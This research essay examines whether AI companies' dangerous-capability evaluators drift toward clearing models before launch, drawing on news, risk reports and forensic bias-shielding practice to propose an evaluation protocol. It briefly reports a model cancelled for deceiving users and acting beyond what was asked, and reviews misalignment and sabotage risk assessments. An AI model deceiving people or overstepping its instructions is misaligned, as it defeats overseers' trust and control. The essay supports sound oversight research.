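The experiments on forensic examiners and hired experts make it plausible that AI evaluators drift towards release, that is, reach a more favourable conclusion from the same evidence because a launch is pending. The public evidence on whether they do is mostly news reports, the companies' own documents and a handful of outside reviews.

An observation is evidence of drift only if it is more likely when evaluators drift than when they don't. Pressure to finish quickly is weak evidence by itself, since people can judge fairly under pressure. A clearance just before a big launch is also weak evidence, because the model may really be below the capability threshold. Much stronger evidence would be a company changing which scores it considered alarming after seeing the results. The best evidence would be a comparison in which people who knew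 nothing about the launch read the same transcripts and consistently found more danger in them than the original evaluators had.

### Less time for testing

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and other testers had recently been given only days to evaluate models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had only days for o3, which OpenAI was about to release, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

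Some of the complaints were about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had committed to checking whether people could misuse its models to develop biological weapons, which can involve training a version of the model on custom data. The Financial Times found that it had done such training only for older, less capable models. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing intermediate versions of models that it then continued to develop.

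OpenAI replied that those versions were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI released o3 five days after the article. Some outside testers still had only days to test models in 2026. But OpenAI spent more than three weeks on further tests of Astra after its first warning about that model, so the company can take longer when early results are alarming enough.

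The 2025 report is good evidence that competition shortened the tests. It is much weaker evidence of drift, because a short test will miss dangerous capabilities even if the evaluators are impartial.

By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson was unusually well placed to see how test results became published conclusions, so a specific account from him of a verdict that changed under pressure would be strong evidence, but a general complaint about culture could just as easily refer to workload or priorities.

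### Verdicts without an explanation

In 2025 critics argued that the companies' evaluation reports mostly didn't support their safety claims. In its report on o3, for example, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which is the ability it defines as High capability. OpenAI published results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged o3 to be below High, and didn't say what results would have led it to a different judgment.

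Anthropic's handling of one biology test looks a little more like drift. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said models had become too good at LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology, for the test to rule out danger. When it released the Claude 4 models, it reported that they scored below its level of concern on LAB-Bench and didn't mention its earlier view. A team that hoped to clear the models might do this, but so might one that reused an old template. Anthropic gave the stronger of the two models stricter safeguards anyway, so the LAB-Bench result can't have mattered much to that decision.

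In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 items from STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know to assess a chemical or biological test. At least one report fully met eight of the items, and at least one partly met another eight, but no report met the remaining seven.

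One of those seven items is a statement of which results would have led to a different conclusion. None of the three companies specified this concretely. If a company never published its decision criterion, outsiders can't tell whether its evaluators have moved it. Anthropic did publish a level of concern for each test, but not how it combined the results into a verdict. The researchers accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, but they still recommend that it publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest more danger than it expects.

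The comparison also found cases where a detail of the test hid what a model could do. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a multiple-choice virology test with one right answer per question, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. But SecureBio publicly recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI had picked the more flattering test.

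Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. DeepMind had concluded that the model couldn't yet consistently help people through the key stages of making a weapon. That may well have been right, since answering questions is easier than guiding someone through a practical procedure, but readers couldn't check it from the scores.

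The researchers examined only three reports, all from spring 2025, and had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. They also left out uplift trials and probing by experts, where evaluators have the most discretion.

Elicitation can produce large errors even when scoring is mechanical. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic said the two scores weren't directly comparable. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its own test of AI research, then raised the figure to about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. The correction made the model look more dangerous, so a company determined to make its models look safe would probably not have published it.

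Companies also see their results before choosing which to publish. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that companies consistently report results for capability benchmarks but omit results for most safety benchmarks. Selective reporting could mislead the public even if evaluators judged every result correctly.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

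METR has seen unpublished versions of several of Anthropic's risk reports, so it can check the company's conclusions against more evidence than the published versions contain. It has repeatedly accepted a report's conclusion while criticising the argument for it.

Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The claim relied partly on a survey of how people used Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few participants, was poorly framed and offered answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably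 have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covered misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence might still support "very low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but didn't redact anything, and the reviewers didn't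 change any of their conclusions.

People who knew the answer they wanted before they started might well produce a weak argument for a true conclusion, but so might people who were busy or who found the conclusion too obvious to argue for carefully. METR's agreement is also hard to interpret, because if the risk really was low, an impartial reviewer and a lenient one would both have agreed with Anthropic. METR had also agreed in October 2025, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the company's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. A reviewer's independence matters most when the company's conclusion is wrong or close to wrong.

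In November 2026, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

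Both descriptions fit the central estimate, but Anthropic's omits the uncertainty and sounds more reassuring. Its staff evidently noticed the uncertainty, because they discussed it in the private version. This looks more like a choice about public wording than a biased reading of the evidence, and shielding evaluators from release dates would probably not have changed it.

Outsiders can't easily judge which organisation was right about the early warning threshold, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. In the forensic experiments, context tended to matter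 most when the evidence was this ambiguous.

### METR's account of its own choices

In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without people's knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR depends on good working relationships with these companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and some smaller judgment calls.

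METR let companies drop out without the public finding out, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. It had more editorial independence than in earlier work because the companies had no right to approve the final report.

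This is direct evidence that an evaluator's need for access affects what it publishes. But METR made these choices knowingly and disclosed them, whereas contextual bias is unintended. Its staff might not have been able to tell if the same relationships also affected how they read ambiguous evidence. METR also planned the exercise as a periodic assessment not tied to product releases, so hiding a launch date from its staff would not have reduced this pressure.

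### Decisions that cost the companies something

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold that required them. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold, so in effect it used a low decision criterion in an uncertain case. This is some evidence that evaluators don't simply clear whatever their company wants to release. But the launch still went ahead, so the decision meant more engineering work and some wrongly blocked questions, while Anthropic could still earn money from the model.

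In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October launch. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Observers had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

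The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can stop a launch. It is weaker evidence about dangerous capability evaluations, because the problem was how the model behaved, not whether it could help with catastrophic harm. OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to release the model, since customers don't want a model that deceives them. It had launched three other models that month, so it still had new products to sell.

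The delay to the original Astra is more relevant, because OpenAI acted on a capability threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave further examples in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. They include a delay to Claude Mythos and very strong biological safeguards, which Amodei attributes partly to concerning results in uplift trials. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Calvin lists decisions in the opposite direction, including the rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Amodei defends as necessary for flexibility.

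These decisions are strong evidence that evaluators don't clear everything, but weak evidence about whether they have drifted modestly. In the earlier invented example, evaluators with a decision criterion of 1 flag 84% of dangerous models, while evaluators who have drifted to 1.5 still flag 69%. A warning about a dangerous model is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely without the drift as with it. Three independent warnings about different dangerous models would give a ratio of about 1.8. Yet the same drift nearly doubles the number of dangerous models that evaluators miss. Companies are also keen to publicise the launches they delayed, whereas the public may never hear about a borderline model that evaluators cleared.

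### Why biased judgment is hard to isolate

Biased judgment, short testing, poor access and weak elicitation all lead to the same visible result, which is a low score followed by a clearance. Let θ be a model's true ability, on the scale used in the invented example. The score that evaluators report is then roughly

x = θ − e − b + ε,

where e is the ability they failed to draw out, b is the amount by which they read the transcripts too leniently, and ε is random error. Suppose θ is 2, the average for a dangerous model, and the evaluators report 1.3. They might have read the transcripts fairly but missed some of the model's ability, so that e is 0.7 and b is zero. Or they might have drawn out everything and graded it too kindly, so that b is 0.7 and e is zero. Outsiders see 1.3 in both cases, and they don't know θ.

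A hurried launch could increase both e and b. Evaluators with three days will miss more of what the model can do, and if they know why they have only three days, they may also grade more leniently. A finding that companies clear more models after short tests therefore wouldn't establish that anyone's judgment had drifted. Poor access can also increase e, because evaluators who can't switch off a model's refusals may never see its full ability. Bias can increase e too, if people stop trying early because they expect the model to be safe.

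The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because longer tests and better access mainly reduce e, while shielding mainly reduces b. Shielding might also reduce e by keeping evaluators from giving up early.

A company could learn something about b by giving old transcripts from its archives to new graders who don't know which model wrote them, when it was due for release, or what the original evaluators decided. The transcripts are fixed, so poor elicitation can't explain a difference between the old grades and the new ones. If the new graders consistently found more danger, that would suggest drift but wouldn't prove it. They might be stricter because of their training, or because they have since learned what people can do with such help.

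### An experiment with release dates

The randomised experiment proposed earlier would rule out most of these alternative explanations. All the evaluators would grade the same transcripts in the same number of hours, but only a randomly chosen half would hear that the company planned to launch the model in ten days and expected it to earn a lot of money. Because the transcripts are the same, e is the same for both groups, so any difference in grades too large to be chance must come from the launch information.

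Most of the transcripts should be close calls, with a few obvious ones to check that evaluators are paying attention. Some should come from a model known to have the dangerous capability and some from a model known to lack it, so that the researchers can tell which verdicts are wrong. Evaluators should rate how much each transcript would help an attacker before they say whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. If the two groups gave the same ratings but those who knew about the launch issued fewer warnings, knowing about it probably made them demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning. Lower ratings from that group would mean that it had changed how they read the evidence.

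The evaluators also need to believe that the launch is real. An invented date in an online questionnaire might have little effect on people who know that nothing depends on their answers. The experiment would be more realistic inside an AI company, with evaluators who had agreed to a covert test, as the five fingerprint examiners had. The company would have to make sure that no real release decision relied on their grades, and explain the deception to them afterwards.

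The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people, plus one or so as a correction for small samples. Here d is the difference between the groups' average ratings, measured in standard deviations of the spread among evaluators who see the same transcript.

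| Difference (d) | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.425 | 88 |
| 0.2 | 394 |

In the 2013 experiment by Murrie and colleagues, the largest gap between experts who thought they worked for opposing sides was 0.85. If each side had moved equally far from a neutral score, each would have differed from a neutral group by 0.425. Researchers who compare evaluators who know about a launch with evaluators who don't should probably plan for an effect of about that size or smaller.

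It could be hard to recruit 176 people who evaluate frontier models for a living. Researchers could manage with fewer if each person graded several transcripts, because some of the random error would average out. With k transcripts each, the required number falls by a factor of

ρ + (1 − ρ) / k,

where ρ is the correlation between one evaluator's leniency on different transcripts. If ρ is 0.3 and everyone grades ten transcripts, the factor is 0.37, and an effect of 0.5 needs about 25 people in each group instead of 64. More transcripts help less if ρ is high, since someone who is generous on one transcript will then tend to be generous on all of them.

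A small experiment that found no effect wouldn't be very reassuring. With 20 people in each group and one transcript per person, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.9 standard deviations, which is larger than any effect in the 2013 experiment. They should also test for an effect in either direction, because some evaluators might become stricter when they learn that a model is about to be released.

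Grading transcripts is only part of an evaluator's work, so the experiment would miss people who stop testing too early. Researchers could instead give each evaluator a live model and plenty of time and compute, again tell half of them about a launch, and record how much time and compute they used and what they got the model to do. This would take days per person instead of hours, and would probably need more people, because evaluators differ in their skill at elicitation as well as in how they grade.

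## How forensic laboratories keep information from examiners

Forensic laboratories began shielding examiners from irrelevant information before anyone had measured how often it distorts real casework. Some put a person between the police and the examiner, or control the order in which the examiner sees the evidence. Others have a second examiner repeat the work without knowing the first one's answer. Researchers have written much more about how to carry out these procedures than about whether they work.

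### The case manager

*Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018) summarizes a research project on bloodstains and handwriting. It describes a "case manager model", in which managers know the full context of a case and examiners get only the information their analysis requires.

Suppose the police send a laboratory a crowbar from a burglary, with a note that the suspect has two previous convictions. The case manager reads the note, talks to the detective, and decides which tests to run and in what order. The examiner receives the crowbar and an instruction to look for fingerprints. The manager mentions that the crowbar lay in the rain, because that affects how the examiner should recover prints, but leaves out the convictions. If the examiner wants to know whether anyone wiped the handle, the manager asks the detective and passes on only the answer.

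In *Sequential Unmasking* (2008), Krane, Ford and colleagues proposed that the manager could choose the DNA tests and even supervise them until the laboratory has a DNA profile, which a shielded analyst would then interpret. They worried that managers might accidentally reveal details to analysts, and suggested that laboratories may eventually need an "information firewall" between the two.

Nobody shields the manager, however. A manager who is convinced of the suspect's guilt might order the tests most likely to incriminate him and skip one that could clear him, and the examiner can't correct for the missing test.

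### Sequential unmasking

A manager can withhold a confession for good, but the examiner has to see the suspect's sample at some point. Sequential unmasking delays information that is both necessary and potentially biasing. Krane and colleagues proposed it for DNA, with these steps:

1. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample alone, and records which genetic variants it contains, how many people contributed to it, and how likely it is that the test missed some variants.
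2. The analyst writes down which variants would include someone as a possible contributor and which would exclude them.
3. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and updates the list for the remaining, unknown contributor.
4. The laboratory calculates how common people who fit the list are in the population.
5. The analyst sees the suspects' profiles and checks them against the list.

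Suppose the sample clearly shows variants 12 and 15 at one genetic marker, with a faint signal at 17 that could be noise. An analyst who already knows that the suspect has a 17 may decide the signal is real. Under sequential unmasking, the analyst has to decide without knowing the suspect's variants. The fourth step matters because if an analyst loosened the list to fit the suspect, more strangers would fit it too, and a frequency based on the stricter list would then overstate the evidence.

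Analysts already work this way when the police have no suspect and search a DNA database for one. Krane and colleagues take this as proof that the procedure is feasible.

The 2008 version of sequential unmasking let analysts freely change their first interpretation after seeing the suspect's sample, as long as they documented the changes. In *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), Dror, Thompson and colleagues objected that a documented change can still be biased. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, restricts these later changes. For example, a laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete them.

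A laboratory could also restrict changes to an examiner's analysis according to the examiner's confidence. The examiner would mark each feature of a fingerprint as certain, less certain or questionable before seeing the suspect's print. Changing a questionable feature later would be easy to justify, but the laboratory could forbid changes to a certain one or require a blind review by another examiner. If most features were questionable, several examiners could interpret the print independently and then agree on an interpretation before any of them saw the suspect's print.

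In the Mayfield case, a ban on changes would have preserved four features that the first examiner had marked correctly, and one mistake. A ban seems worthwhile there in hindsight, but the preserved mistake shows why Dror and colleagues wanted limits instead of a complete ban. Dror reports that the FBI's laboratory later put more emphasis on a linear approach, partly because of the Inspector General's findings about circular reasoning in that case.

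### Three criteria and a worksheet

Many forensic experts don't compare a trace with a suspect's sample, so in 2021 Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version for any kind of expert decision. It orders information by biasing power, objectivity and relevance. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) defines biasing power as how strongly the information might push someone towards a particular conclusion, objectivity as how little its meaning depends on who interprets it, and relevance as how essential it is to the task.

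Experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist, for example, should examine the body before reading anything about the death, according to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*. *Operation makalu air crash* applies these criteria to identifying the dead by their teeth. An examiner who knows that a missing person had a gap between the upper front teeth may be biased when examining the body, so the examiner should read the dental records afterwards.

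The criteria can conflict. For example, a suspect's fingerprint is both highly relevant and highly biasing. Quigley-McBride and colleagues offer a worksheet on which the user rates each piece of information from 1 to 5 on each criterion, with higher numbers for information that is more biasing, more subjective or less relevant. They suggest ratings for common kinds of information, based on published experiments, but give no formula for combining the criteria.

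One line of the worksheet might look like this for a burglary where police have a fingerprint but no suspect. The ratings and plan follow their suggestions.

| Worksheet entry | What the user writes |
|---|---|
| Information | Ranked list of similar prints |
| Source | Search of a fingerprint database |
| Biasing power | 4 |
| Subjectivity | 4 |
| Irrelevance | 3 |
| Reason | Examiners tend to favour the print at the top, but they need the candidates to make a comparison |
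| Plan | A second analyst runs the search, shuffles the candidates and hides the scores. The examiner records a conclusion, then sees the ranking, and must document and justify any change |

A confession scores 5 for biasing power, 3 for subjectivity and 5 for irrelevance, so the plan would be to withhold it. Information about which side hired the expert scores 4, 1 and 5 on the same measures. The crime-scene sample scores 1, 3 and 1, though a badly smudged print could score 5 for subjectivity.

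Quigley-McBride and colleagues say that a laboratory could set cut-off ratings above which examiners never see the information, but they leave open what the cut-offs should be. They think the method works best if a case manager sorts the information before it reaches the examiner. They also allow examiners to fill in the worksheet as they go, which protects them much less because an examiner who rates a confession 5 for biasing power has already read it. The worksheet still gives the court a record that the examiner saw the confession.

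### Blind verification

In most firearms cases at the Houston Forensic Science Center, a second examiner checks the first one's work and can see the first examiner's notes and conclusions. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman et al., 2019) describes a blind version of this check. The firearms section's management picks a case and hides the first examiner's notes and conclusions, and the second examiner repeats the work from the beginning. The manager records both conclusions before the examiners discuss them. If they disagree, they explain their reasons and try to agree on a conclusion. If they can't, a third examiner analyzes the evidence independently.

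Hiding the first examiner's conclusion from the second seems to make a big difference. Mattijssen and colleagues studied real firearms casework in *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case* (2020). Second examiners disagreed with 12.5% of the proposed conclusions when they knew what those were, and with 42.3% when they didn't. The study measured disagreement rather than accuracy, so the blind examiners may often have been wrong. Some of the extra disagreement could also be minor, because the examiners were judging the strength of the evidence, and someone who can see a colleague's answer may let a small difference pass. Even so, the examiners who knew the first conclusion disagreed less than a third as often, so their reviews can't have been very independent.

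Seniority may also reintroduce bias after the blind stage. In the same study, a proposed conclusion had about 2.5 times higher odds of becoming the final one if it came from a higher-status examiner. Those examiners may have been right more often, but a laboratory can only investigate this if it keeps both original opinions.

In Houston, eight of the first 40 blind verifications led to a discussion because the examiners disagreed. They reached agreement every time, so the laboratory never needed a third examiner.

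### Houston's planted cases

Accredited laboratories must test their staff, but the staff usually know which cases are tests. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on disguised test samples than on declared ones. In September 2015 the Houston laboratory therefore began blind quality control, slipping test cases with known answers into ordinary work.

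A separate quality division, which reports directly to the laboratory's executives, prepares most of the mock cases. Its staff generate a case number in the police records system, use a fake-name website to invent a suspect, and choose a Houston address from an online map. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the supplier's label, and seal the tubes in the kit the police use. Many drug samples come from evidence the police were about to destroy.

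Fingerprint cases need more preparation. Staff volunteers provide the prints, and the local database lists them under false names. The state and national databases list the volunteers under their real names, so the laboratory plants only test cases involving property and other non-violent crimes, because examiners search only the local database for those. Each request for analysis appears to come from a real police officer who has agreed to this. The quality division tells the officer about the request in case an examiner calls with a question.

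By the end of 2018 the division had submitted 973 test cases. Analysts had completed 901 of them and recognised 51, or about 6%, as tests. Some noticed that the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. Two drug analysts who worked near each other realised that their samples were almost identical. One examiner found fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. Another thought that a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly called the case a test, although she had never examined that gun.

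The laboratory gives a Starbucks gift card to anyone who spots a test and fines anyone who guesses wrong a dollar. It uses the reasons people give for their suspicions to disguise the tests better. The count of 51 spotted tests could still be too low, because an analyst might suspect a test and not say so.

Analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 665 of the cases were in toxicology or seized drugs, where analysts rely heavily on instruments and context is less likely to influence the result. The laboratory also counted a fingerprint case as satisfactory if the database failed to list the right person, since the examiner then could not have found the match. But the planted cases exposed weaknesses in the laboratory's procedures. In one case an analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone, and in another a supervisor and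 an analyst both missed a ticked box that asked for fingerprint work. The laboratory changed its procedures after each.

Firearms examination involves more judgment. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 planted cases from December 2015 to June 2021, many of them deliberately difficult. Examiners never matched items from different guns or excluded items from the same gun. But they reported "inconclusive" in 40% of comparisons. The rate was 31% when the same gun had fired both items and 74% when different guns had.

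The laboratory accepts an inconclusive result if it is technically sound, so an examiner can avoid errors by rarely committing to an answer. The difference between 31% and 74% suggests that examiners required much more evidence for an exclusion than for a match. Neuman and colleagues think this is reasonable, because ammunition, wear or damage can make two bullets from one gun look different. But an inconclusive result doesn't clear an innocent suspect. The cases were deliberately difficult, so examiners may give fewer inconclusive results in ordinary work.

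These results don't measure contextual bias in Houston, because the laboratory didn't vary the context. It could measure this bias by planting the same evidence twice, once with a story that suggests the suspect is guilty and once without. Hundl and colleagues already hope to give the same item to several analysts, which would at least show how often analysts disagree.

### Evidence that shielding reduces bias

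Critics of sequential unmasking soon pointed out that there was little evidence for it. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, replied to Krane and colleagues that nobody knew how common this bias was among DNA analysts, and that laboratories adopting the procedure wouldn't know whether it had done any good. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, noted that several of the experiments Krane and colleagues cited had tested students, and warned that a hasty remedy could cause worse problems than the bias.

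Krane and colleagues answered that people in general tend to see what they expect, and that sequential unmasking has "virtually no cost", though they gave no figures. Their argument is convincing for steps that take little effort, such as writing down an interpretation before opening the suspect's file, but much less so for anything that needs extra staff.

In a small 1984 experiment, Miller had 12 trained document examiners study three forged cheques. Six of them received potentially biasing information along with one suspect's handwriting, and four of those six wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed the cheques. The other six received no such information and made no mistakes. If shielding made no difference, all four errors would fall in the unshielded group only about 3% of the time. But the shielded examiners also had handwriting from three suspects instead of one, which may have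 helped by making it less obvious whom the police had in mind.

A newer and larger experiment separates withholding information from delaying it. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, asked 308 people, most with no experience of risk assessment, to judge whether a fictional rapist would reoffend. They all used a standard scale, based on facts such as the man's age and past convictions, that put his risk below average. They then said whether their own assessment was higher, lower or the same.

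One group never received further information. Before applying the scale, a second group also read facts that the scale doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim. A third group read those facts only after applying the scale and learning the result.

| When participants read the extra facts | Share who departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before applying the scale | 76% |
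| After applying the scale | 72% |

Withholding the extra facts therefore helped a lot, and delaying them helped little or not at all. The data were about 7.5 times as likely if delay had no effect as if it reduced departures from the scale. Excluding people who had used the scale incorrectly lowered that ratio to 2.75, so the evidence that delay doesn't help is not overwhelming. Almost half of the people who never saw the extra facts also departed from the scale, nearly always upwards, which suggests they already had strong beliefs about sex offenders.

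This study tested only part of the procedure that Dror and colleagues recommend. Nobody told the participants to ignore the extra facts or limited how far they could depart from the scale. Departing from it wasn't necessarily an error, because the man was fictional and someone might sensibly think that a lack of empathy matters. But the participants had to explain their assessments, and about three quarters of those who saw the extra facts and went above the scale gave those facts as their reason. Requiring examiners to justify their changes may therefore achieve little if they think the irrelevant information is a good justification.

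Order also made little difference in the gunshot experiment by Dror and colleagues, where the background story outweighed the autopsy whichever came first. The researchers suggest that order matters less when the physical evidence provides very little information, as in those cases, or when it is conclusive. Order could still matter when the evidence falls between these extremes, as it does in much of the difficult forensic work.

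CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) says that the expanded method "is still effective when used at any point in the analyst's workflow". These two experiments make that hard to believe. Sequencing can protect the first judgment, because the examiner makes it before seeing the biasing information, but it doesn't reliably protect the final one. The value of sequencing therefore depends on whether anyone uses the first judgment, for instance by reporting it to the court alongside the final one.

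None of these studies shows that a laboratory made fewer mistakes in real cases after it began shielding its examiners. That would be hard to measure because nobody knows the right answer in most real cases. A laboratory with a programme like Houston's could compare errors on planted cases before and after the change, though it would need many difficult cases to detect an improvement.

### Cost and uptake

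Blind checking may add little to a laboratory's costs or workload. Osborne and Taylor's *Contextual information management* (2018) describes a New Zealand agency that tried it on bloodstain evidence. After ten cases, there was widespread agreement that it had little effect on staffing, cost or time per item. The trial was small, however, and the agency had designed the procedure to disrupt its work as little as possible. Houston uses blind verification for only about one firearms case a month.

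Planted cases cost more than conventional tests. Hundl and colleagues report that Houston spent about $30,000 on supplies for planted cases in 2018, almost all of it on blood samples, and about $28,000 on conventional tests from outside suppliers. They estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time people, so staff time is probably the larger expense. A programme also needs help from the police, who in Houston provide case numbers, old evidence and officers' names.

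It is unclear how many laboratories shield their examiners. Quigley-McBride and colleagues say a growing number use linear sequential unmasking, but they give no figure and note that few have published accounts of how they use it. In a set of training slides, Kukucka (2022) listed two published "success stories", one of them about insects found on bodies. Neuman and colleagues knew of few laboratories that had introduced blind testing and published the results.

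Examiners' attitudes are part of the reason. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, a global survey by Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues, found that most examiners thought they were immune to bias or could overcome it through willpower, and that fewer than half supported blind testing. Examiners who think they can resist bias will see shielding as extra work for no benefit.

Some kinds of work are also hard to shield. Oberlader and Verschuere point out that forensic psychologists have to analyse everything in a case file, so a manager can delay information but not withhold it. Crime scene investigators usually know the type of incident before they arrive. *Decision-making at the crime scene* reports that Dror and Kukucka want them to assess the scene before they learn anything else, but says it is unclear how this would work.

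Laboratories have a selfish reason to adopt these procedures. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony when they heard the expert had followed procedures to reduce bias.

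## A shielding protocol for frontier model evaluation

An AI company could adapt these forensic procedures to its own evaluations in ten steps:

1. List everything the evaluators could learn about the model and its release, and sort it into relevant and irrelevant.
2. Appoint an information manager outside the product organisation.
3. Fix the tasks, the elicitation effort, the stopping rule and the decision rule before anyone sees a result.
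4. Give each model version a code name, and mix in older models.
5. Have the answers scored by people who don't know which model wrote them.
6. Record the judgment, and the evaluators' confidence in it, before unmasking anything.
7. Have a second evaluator repeat the key judgment without knowing the first.
8. Log every change that anyone makes after unmasking.
9. Leave the weighing of commercial facts to the people who decide on release.
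10. Plant models of known ability among the real ones, as blind quality control.

Nobody has tested this combination of steps on evaluators of AI models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the effect of cognitive and contextual biases on evaluators as an open research question. The case for most of the steps therefore rests on forensic practice, although experiments on AI graders (models that score other models' answers) now provide some direct evidence.

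### Before the model arrives

The list should cover any information that could reach the evaluators, including launch plans, revenue forecasts, internal test results and remarks by senior staff. Someone other than the evaluators then applies the relevance test to each item. This would probably take a day or two the first time and less afterwards, because most items recur with every model. The list itself could reveal the information being withheld, so evaluators should see only its categories, such as "commercial plans".

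A bigger risk is withholding too much information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that deeper access can make evaluation results more accurate. For instance, an evaluator who can read a model's reasoning can more easily tell a refusal from a real inability. Evaluators should therefore receive technical information by default, and the information manager should have to justify withholding any of it.

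The information manager has to know the launch plan without being responsible for meeting it. A product manager whose bonus depends on the date would be a poor choice, while someone from internal audit might be suitable. Product staff contact the evaluators only through the information manager, which prevents anyone from casually mentioning that the launch is in three weeks. The job could take much of one person's time during an evaluation, and routing contact this way would slow down technical questions unless engineers had a separate channel for reporting faults.

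Managers can leak information by accident. If a manager asks every morning whether the biology results are ready, the evaluators learn that there is a hurry. Because managers are not shielded themselves, they may also pass on reassuring facts more readily than alarming ones. A record of what they passed on or withheld, and why, would let an auditor check for this later.

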